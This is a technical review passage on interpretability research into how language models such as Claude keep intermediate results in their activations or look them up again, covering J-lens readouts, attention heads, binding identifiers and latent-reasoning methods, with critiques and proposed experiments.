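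This content also seems to be separate from Claude's processing of the text it is reading. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They ran similar tests for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each category. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens readouts by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for the property itself and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction moved this probe by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six.

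However, the words "citrus fruits" are still in the prompt, where every later token can attend to them. Mentioning a concept without any instruction to think about it brought it into the J-space in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it made this only modestly more common. Telling Claude not to think about the concept had little effect, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced the concept's presence well below the level for a bare mention in every model tested. So Claude has some control over what enters the J-space, but the citrus result may come mostly from attending to a word it has just read.

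The calculation 3² − 2 is a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, 7. At the same point in "crookedly", the readout still showed "arithmetic" and then "nine" before "seven". If Claude had worked out the answer earlier and kept it, one might expect "seven" to appear without these steps. The sequence looks more like a calculation done again at that token, although earlier tokens could in principle have passed on each step separately. When Claude also had to think about citrus fruits, "seven" appeared only at a later word, which is also not what one would expect if the result had stayed active throughout.

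A better test would use content that appears nowhere in the prompt and that the model can't easily work out again. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this with seven prompts that asked the model to think of an item from a category and not reveal it yet. The item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens readouts while it was reading the request. In the base model, before training as an assistant, it usually wasn't. This suggests that the model chose the item early, but it might also have picked the same item again when answering because that was its most likely choice. Swapping the item only during the request would show whether the later answer depends on the first choice.

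The test in which Claude had to detect an implanted thought suggests that it looks content up again. When the researchers injected nothing but began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", which was a top J-lens readout at a comma in the user's message. When they injected a concept into that message, Claude didn't mention it until it had to name the thought, as one would expect if it read the concept from the message at that point.

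### Content that stays the same across tokens

In ordinary text, the top J-lens token in the middle layers stays the same across nearby positions more often than chance would predict. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract content persists as the model reads, but it doesn't show that one token passed the content to the next. A passage about whales could produce "whale" at every token because every token attends to the same earlier words. Similarly, each new animal in the word lists could have renewed the category. The comparison is also between positions at the same layer, and content in layer 50 at one token can't reach layer 50 at the next. The lens also favours directions whose effects last, as Ostrow and colleagues showed in small models.

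In two examples, the text supplies the content less directly. When Claude counted to five, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. They look like a record of progress, but Claude could easily have inferred them from the last number it had written. In the other example, Claude wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "night". "Fight" was in the J-space at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. The swap covered every token position, so the plan could have passed from token to token, or each token could have looked it up at the start of the line.

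### Bridging a gap

Dehaene and Naccache describe a test meant to isolate the maintenance of information across a gap. Animals can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without awareness, but a gap of one or two seconds between the stimuli seems to make awareness necessary. In preliminary results, ablating Claude's J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" from "violin" when distractor words separated them, but not when the two words were adjacent.

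The J-space might carry "violin", or the expectation of "river", across the distractors. Alternatively, Claude might need the J-space only at the end, to find "violin" in the cache. Longer sequences might also be harder, so that the same ablation does more harm. Dehaene and Naccache give no figures, so it is hard to judge. Ablating the J-space only at the distractors, and then only at the last word, would separate the first two explanations.

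### Heads that carry J-space content

If J-space content moves between tokens, some attention heads must carry it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such heads in the model's weights by measuring how much each head amplifies J-lens directions, compared with random ones, and how faithfully it copies them. To illustrate the copying measure, suppose a head turns the direction for 21 into a vector whose cosine similarity is 0.6 with the direction for 21, 0.7 with the one for 31 and 0.2 with the one for 42. The correct direction ranks second, so the head scores 1/2 for it. A head for which the correct direction always ranks first scores 1, before a correction for heads that copy everything equally well.

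They ranked each head on both measures, scored it by the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Most were in the first half of the band, where later layers can still use the content they bring in. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens directions together, which preserved the angles between them but changed where they pointed in the residual stream. No heads stood out nearly as much for the rotated directions.

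They then switched off the broadcast heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected concept | Rate falls from 0.54 to 0.09 | Rate stays the same or rises slightly |

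The last result is the strongest. The experimenters put the concept into the user's message, Claude named it in its reply, and the link between the two depended heavily on a small set of heads chosen only from their weights. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation because the effect on next-token predictions was small.

Still, these heads could support either account. A head that copies faithfully could pass content to the next token or fetch it from two hundred tokens back, and its weights don't determine which. Measuring how far back the heads attend during the task would help distinguish the two. Since 67% of the top readouts survived even at the most affected layers, much of the J-space content at a token evidently originates at that token or arrives by other routes.

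### Finding the right item

A lookup needs an address as well as content. If a problem implies that Ann has 21 apples and Bob has 42, the model must retrieve 21 when the question is about Ann. J-lens directions seem better suited to content than to addresses. Gurnee and colleagues found that these directions interact strongly with the weights that determine what an attention head copies. They interact more weakly with the weights that determine which tokens the head attends to, though still more than random directions do.

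In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models solve this problem with binding identifiers, which work like matching tags on an entity and its attribute. In a simplified form, the activations would be

- Ann: a + b₁, and her number: n₂₁ + c₁
- Bob: b + b₂, and his number: n₄₂ + c₂

where a, b, n₂₁ and n₄₂ represent the names and numbers, and the other vectors are the tags. A question about Ann leads to tag b₁, and attention then looks for the number with tag c₁. If this is right, adding b₂ − b₁ to Ann's activation and b₁ − b₂ to Bob's should give Ann 42 apples and Bob 21, although no name or number has changed. Feng and Steinhardt found that edits of this kind did change which attributes a model assigned to which entities.

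Dai, Heinzerling and Inui reported in 2024 that a low-dimensional subspace encodes much of this information as an order. In one example, coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H. They used PCA to find the ordering direction and then moved activations along it. The model then answered that Box Z contained the stone. When they moved the activations further, it answered that Box Z contained the map.

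This resembles the separate subspaces for first, second and third place in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, except that each of those carried the remembered location itself. Here the subspace seems to carry only an item's place in the list, while the item stays in the context. An edit to a small subspace can therefore change an answer predictably even if the subspace contains a pointer and not the answer. In the sum, a direction that appears to hold 21 could represent the number or only mark where to find it. The swaps that made Claude calculate with 63 suggest that it represents the number, since the prompt contained no 63 to point to.

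A model may also represent an item differently depending on whether it is currently dealing with that item. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models use a different format for the names and traits of the entity under discussion than for those of earlier entities, and can answer explicit questions only from the format used for the current entity.

### Two self-published studies

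Two less established studies reach contrasting results. In *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models keep apart two values for the same thing, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. In three models with about 3 billion parameters each, both colours were still decodable when the text mentioned the cup again. They report that the models read the pairing from the original context at each query rather than setting it once and keeping it. They base this on the effect decaying as a retrieval effect would, which is fairly weak evidence because a store that gradually faded could look similar.

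Their evidence on how the models choose between the colours is more detailed. In Qwen2.5-3B, they trained subspaces of different sizes to switch the answer from blue to green. One dimension was enough in 88% of cases and four were enough in all of them, while a random direction worked in 58%. An eight-dimensional subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also worked on others, such as paintings or dreams. The transfer scores were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 in the three models, so two only just passed the threshold of 0.70. As with DAS, a trained subspace may change the answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

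Steele and colleagues also gave the models a task in which an object's colour determined who received it. Editing one trained subspace changed the reported colour in every case without changing the recipient, while editing another changed the recipient without changing the reported colour. If both answers came from a single stored colour, editing it should change both. This suggests that the model either keeps a separate copy of the colour for each answer or uses separate routes to the source.

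The other study is a preliminary experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents. It measured the timescale of directions in the residual stream, meaning how many tokens pass before the value along a direction stops resembling its earlier value. For at least 90% of random directions, the timescale was at most one token. Among directions chosen for their persistence, the slowest tenth had timescales of about 17 tokens or more, but shuffling the tokens within each document reduced this to one token. 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the persistence above that of a typical random direction. Random directions within the subspace they span had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for the first 31 principal components.

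This looks like a compact subspace for lasting content, but it's a poor candidate for holding the 21. The slow directions mostly tracked the type of document, including its register, formatting and leftovers from web scraping. These stay the same throughout a passage, whereas a running total has to change. The experiment also didn't test whether the model uses these directions. Their persistence can't come from passing content from each token to the next, because 12 layers allow at most 12 hops and the slowest direction had a timescale of 492 tokens. Either attention retrieves information from much further back, or the same cues keep recurring in the text. The slow directions lie unusually close to the directions in which attention writes, as expected under either explanation.

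### An experiment to separate keeping from fetching

Most of the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues covered every token position at once, so they would change the answer whether the model had kept the 21, looked it up or calculated it again. Distinguishing these possibilities would require restricting each edit to one part of the text.

For example, a prompt could say that Ann has 4 + 17 apples, continue with a hundred tokens about the weather, and then ask for twice Ann's number plus 7. The normal answer is 49. The experimenter would make one of three edits, each of which changes the answer to 69 if the model depends on what was edited:

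1. Replace 21 with 31 at the weather tokens only.
2. Let the model read the weather text normally. Then, before it reads the question, replace 21 with 31 in the cached keys and values from the 17 to the end of Ann's sentence.
3. At the same moment, replace the cached keys and values of the 4 with those of a 14, and leave everything else as it was.

| How the model gets the 21 | Edit the weather tokens | Edit the cached 21 | Edit the cached 4 |
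|---|---|---|---|
| Kept active by relay | 69 | 49 | 49 |
| Looked up as a finished result | 49 | 69 | 49 |
| Calculated again from 4 and 17 | 49 | 49 | 69 |

The experimenter should not make the second and third edits before the model reads about the weather, because a relay would then pick up the changed value and the answer would be 69 in that case too. A model that combined several methods might give 69 only when two of the edits were made together. The experimenter should also vary the length of the weather text, since a relay ought to fail as the distance grows.

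Merin's arithmetic experiments on Qwen2.5-7B come closest to this. Replacing the activations at the tokens in between almost never transferred the sub-answer, which is strong evidence against a relay through those tokens. Replacing one of the original numbers usually did, but that change was in place before the model read the rest of the problem, so it would also have altered any sub-answer the model stored along the way. The results therefore don't show whether the model looked up a finished sub-answer or calculated it only when needed.

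## What changes over a longer chain of reasoning?

If a model computes 21 while answering (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing out its steps, it has to keep that number in its activations or cache. If it first writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can retrieve the number from the text later. A model that writes out its steps may therefore need less internal memory, or may need to hold a value only until the current step ends.

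### More steps than layers

Writing also lets a model take more serial steps than its layers alone allow. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma prove how much this adds to what transformers can compute by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

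If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision answers immediately, it can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can. Unless they are enormous, such circuits can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If the transformer can write T tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit is. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the outputs that feed the next gate, and the same few layers compute that gate. For the string 1011, a model could write 1, 1, 0, 1, where each entry is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit.

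The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In the same paper's experiments, though, written steps greatly improved the accuracy of small trained transformers on serial tasks, especially when the transformers had few layers.

It also doesn't establish the length at which a particular model fails. A 60-layer model could combine the digits of a string in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and cover 1,000 digits in ten rounds. Repeated squaring is harder to shorten. Suppose the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and repeat this a thousand times. Nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the large number's factors. With no shortcut, a 60-layer model that answered immediately would have to do about 17 squarings per layer.

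The text can carry only a little information between steps, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the activation that produced it has thousands of entries. The rest of what the model worked out at that position stays in the cache, where only layers above the one that computed it can use it.

### Deleting the J-space when the steps are written down

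When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest J-lens directions, Claude did much better on school maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They take this to mean that the written text stores what the J-space would otherwise hold.

That is plausible, since a model that has written "4 + 17 =" can continue without any unwritten result. But the deletion spared the most likely next tokens, which almost certainly include "21" when Claude is about to write it. If Claude has to answer "49" immediately, 21 is probably not a likely next token, so the deletion can remove its direction. Written working would therefore hold up better under the deletion even if Claude relied on the J-space equally in both cases.

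The text could also store the number while the J-space still carries it into the next calculation. A researcher could test this by leaving "21" in the text and replacing 21 with 31 in the J-space just as Claude starts to double it. If Claude wrote 62, the doubling would depend on the J-space copy, whereas 42 would mean it depends on something else, such as the text.

### Results that become separable just before use

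The most direct evidence that a model's subspaces change over a chain of reasoning comes from logic problems. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a fairly small open model, nested expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). The full problems had 31 operations arranged in a five-level tree, where the results of two operations became the inputs to another. For each operation, the model wrote a header, the logic and the result. It got 99% of 256 final answers right, compared with 59% when it answered immediately and the 50% expected from guessing.

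For each operation, they divided the activations into two groups, according to whether the correct result was True or False, and measured how well the groups separated. They used manifold capacity, which doesn't involve training a probe. A two-dimensional example shows how it can differ from a probe's accuracy:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| While the model uses the result | (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) | (−1, 0.2), (−1, −0.2) |
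| Afterwards | (0.2, 1), (0.2, −1) | (−0.2, 1), (−0.2, −1) |

The sign of the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly in both rows, so a probe could score 100% in both. But if we project the points onto a line in a random direction, the groups stay apart for 87% of directions in the first row and only 13% in the second.

Manifold capacity turns this into a number. Reverse the sign of every False activation, and let V be the cone of all non-negative sums of the resulting vectors. Then

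capacity = 2 / N*, where N* = average of ‖projection of t onto V‖²

and t is a random vector whose entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. N* is roughly the number of random dimensions needed to keep the groups apart. In the example it rises from 0.63 to 1.37, and the capacity falls from 3.2 to 1.5.

In Ministral's layer 20, the capacity for each operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, though less, when a later operation used that result. Yet probes could read the result over 90% of the time while the model worked on the next two operations.

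Chun and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b got only 78% of the final answers right. They also found it when Ministral read a description of an applicant and judged whether the person met criteria such as a minimum age or income. The pattern remained when Ministral explained these judgements in its own words, which lowered its accuracy from 100% to 83%.

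When the model used two earlier results as inputs, True and False values of the left input always separated along nearly the same direction, wherever in the tree the input came from. The right input had its own consistent direction. This looks like a pair of reusable slots, similar to the separate subspaces for first and second place in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The direction that separated True from False when the model worked out a result was mostly perpendicular to the one that separated them when the model used that result later. This second finding is weaker evidence, because directions estimated from 256 noisy examples in thousands of dimensions can easily come out nearly perpendicular.

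Chun and colleagues suggest that the model rotates old results out of the way to make room for new ones, and they estimate that the activations vary along only about ten dimensions at a time. But each token has its own residual stream, so the model doesn't need to clear old results to make room. An old result may be hard to separate at a later token because attention has brought little of it there. This explanation fits their finding that the more strongly an operation attended to one of its inputs, the more separable that input was (a correlation of 0.72). The written results and the cache would then be the long-term store, and the two slots would hold only what the current operation needs.

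None of these experiments changes the activations, so they don't show that the change in separability matters. Chun and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model left out the values of the inputs or wrote fifteen asterisks in place of the whole logical expression. The inputs still became separable, so the model wasn't merely preparing to write them. In one caption, they conclude that separability is "functionally necessary", but changing the prompt can't establish that.

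An experimenter could test this by swapping the left input in its slot from True to False. "True and True" should then give False, "True and False" should still give False, and the answer to any xor should reverse. To test whether the fading of old results matters, one could restore an old result to full strength and see whether the model makes more mistakes on the next operation.

### Learning that "attack" means "pick up"

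A long problem may also require a model to remember things that don't change from step to step, such as what an unfamiliar term means. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought. They gave it puzzles that required a sequence of moves to rearrange four blocks, and disguised some versions by replacing the usual terms with unrelated words. For example, "attack" might mean "pick up", and "Block A craves Block B" might mean that A is on top of B. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only 35% of those in one disguised version, for which it wrote about 16,000 tokens on average.

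They made 15 disguised versions with different words and averaged QwQ's activations wherever it mentioned each action. They then subtracted the mean over all the actions to isolate what was specific to each. As the reasoning went on, the activations for words with the same meaning in different versions became more similar. For example, those for "attack" in one version came to resemble those for "illuminate" in another, because both words meant "pick up". The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans.

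To test whether this refinement helps, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the refined vectors from solved puzzles and mixed them into an early part of the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. At each mention of an action between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where v is the refined vector for that action, and rescaled the result to the original length of h. On average, this raised accuracy by a few percentage points at best. From layer 20 onwards, refined vectors did better than random ones, and averages over all the versions did better than vectors from the same version. In the first ten layers even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the ordinary meanings of the words.

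The largest gain for a single version was 11 points, from 33% to 44%. But this was the best result from four layers, and with 100 puzzles the standard error of each accuracy is nearly five points, so some of the gain is probably luck. The opposite edit, subtracting the refined vectors, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors assigned to the wrong actions. QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when the same vector replaced the activations for every action over part of the trace. The refined representations seem to help, but QwQ can evidently identify the actions in other ways.

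When the base model from which QwQ was trained read QwQ's reasoning, it refined its representations almost as quickly. The text therefore seems to be enough to build them, and QwQ's extra training may matter mainly because it makes the model write that text. These representations are not much like a working memory for serial reasoning, because "attack" keeps the same meaning, "pick up", throughout. The model's record of which block is on top of which would be a better comparison with the 21, because every move changes that record.

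### Vectors in place of written steps

Latent reasoning is meant to give a model the extra depth without the text. In Coconut, the model uses its final-layer vector at one position as the input at the next, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it answers. A vector can carry far more information than the 17 bits of a written token. Because the vector enters at the first layer, each latent step gives the model another full pass through its layers. CODI, a related method, trains the model to match some of the internal states of a version that writes out its steps.

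If such a model kept 21 in one latent vector and 42 in the next, deleting either should usually spoil the answer. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models with six latent steps by setting one vector at a time to zero and letting the model compute the later ones from there. On school maths problems, this changed around 10–20% of answers, or somewhat more, in several of the models. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. So the models usually gave the same answer without any particular step. The larger models were less affected than the smaller ones, and the most important step was often in the middle. Setting vectors to zero may also exaggerate the effect, because the models don't normally receive a vector of zeros as input.

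Li and colleagues also made the models answer early, and counted a question as solved by step k if any answer up to that step was right. This count can't fall as k increases, and lucky guesses raise it. With five options per question, as in the common-sense test, six independent guesses would include the right answer 74% of the time. The maths results, where the count often kept rising up to the sixth step, are more convincing because a guessed number is rarely right.

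When the models wrote out their reasoning, a change to one step mainly affected the next, but in the latent models, a change to an early step often affected the last steps directly. If 42 simply replaced 21 as the reasoning went on, we would expect the influence to pass from each step to the next in the latent models too.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent vectors, and only 10.7% of answers changed. When they kept the first vector, 8.7% changed. They describe the early vectors as critical, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 90% of answers staying the same when all the vectors were removed.

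The contrast was even clearer when reasoning was moved from one problem to another. Written reasoning from another problem changed 95% of answers, while latent vectors changed 2.5%. Chang and colleagues nonetheless interpret the latent vectors as a transferable plan, because they pushed the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30% for written reasoning. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the push occurred in fewer than half of cases and almost never changed the answer.

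Nudging an early latent vector in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer could change 24% of answers. Later computation can therefore respond to these vectors, though the model may not normally use that direction. A linear map could also recover much of the content of the written steps from the latent vectors, but the model mostly did not rely on that content.

### Memory blocks

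*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) replaces the loop with a series of fixed memory blocks after the question, which give the model space for intermediate computation. The final version usually has eight blocks, each with two special memory tokens between an opening and a closing marker.

They train the model in two stages. In the first, the model must predict the next written reasoning step after each block, but it can't attend to the earlier written steps. It must therefore either get any intermediate result it needs through the blocks or work it out again from the question. In the second stage, the model must predict the final answer after every block. The table gives the percentage of school maths problems that three small models answered correctly, and how long the 1-billion-parameter Llama model took to begin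 its answer.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Time, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.4 | 23.9 | 36.2 | 16 ms |
| Coconut | 31.1 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 108 ms |
| Memory blocks | 33.6 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 16 ms |
| Written steps | 39.8 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 420 ms |

The model can process all the blocks in a single pass because their tokens are fixed in advance. This makes the method fast, but it also means that the blocks add positions without adding layers. Surprisingly, they still do better than Coconut, which does add depth. These problems may rarely need more serial steps than the layers allow, or Coconut may use its extra passes poorly. Removing latent vectors has only a small effect, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

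The gain over direct answers might not come from memory either. The direct-answer models learned only from questions and answers, whereas the models with memory blocks also learned from written steps, which could have improved their arithmetic. After training, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at about 43% over a wide range of block numbers and sizes. If the model stored successive results in successive blocks, it would probably do noticeably worse with fewer blocks.

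Aichberger and Hochreiter's main evidence for a working memory is that the activations at the blocks were nearly the same for every question before training but differed afterwards. Information about the question evidently reaches the blocks, but the model might not use it. A better test would be to swap the contents of one block between two questions and check whether the answers change as predicted.

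### Trained memory and ordinary models

Even a successful swap would show only that a transformer can learn to use vectors in this way. These methods give the model special positions and reward it for storing something useful there. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text, which it may do by recalling answers, using shortcuts or looking things up in the cache. Lin and colleagues' small model learned to pass the result of each step to the next, but it is limited as evidence about models like Claude for the same reason.

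The uniform activations before training suggest that the ordinary Llama model did little with the blocks, although the special tokens were new to it and it had no reason to use them. Aichberger and Hochreiter also cite several studies in which meaningless filler tokens didn't help language models, or helped only after special training. Redwood Research's filler-text result with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that some newer models can use extra positions without such training, but it doesn't show what they store there.

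Coconut's limited use of its extra vectors is equally weak evidence against working memory in ordinary models. A model that can already carry intermediate results from layer to layer may have little need for extra vectors on problems with only a few steps.
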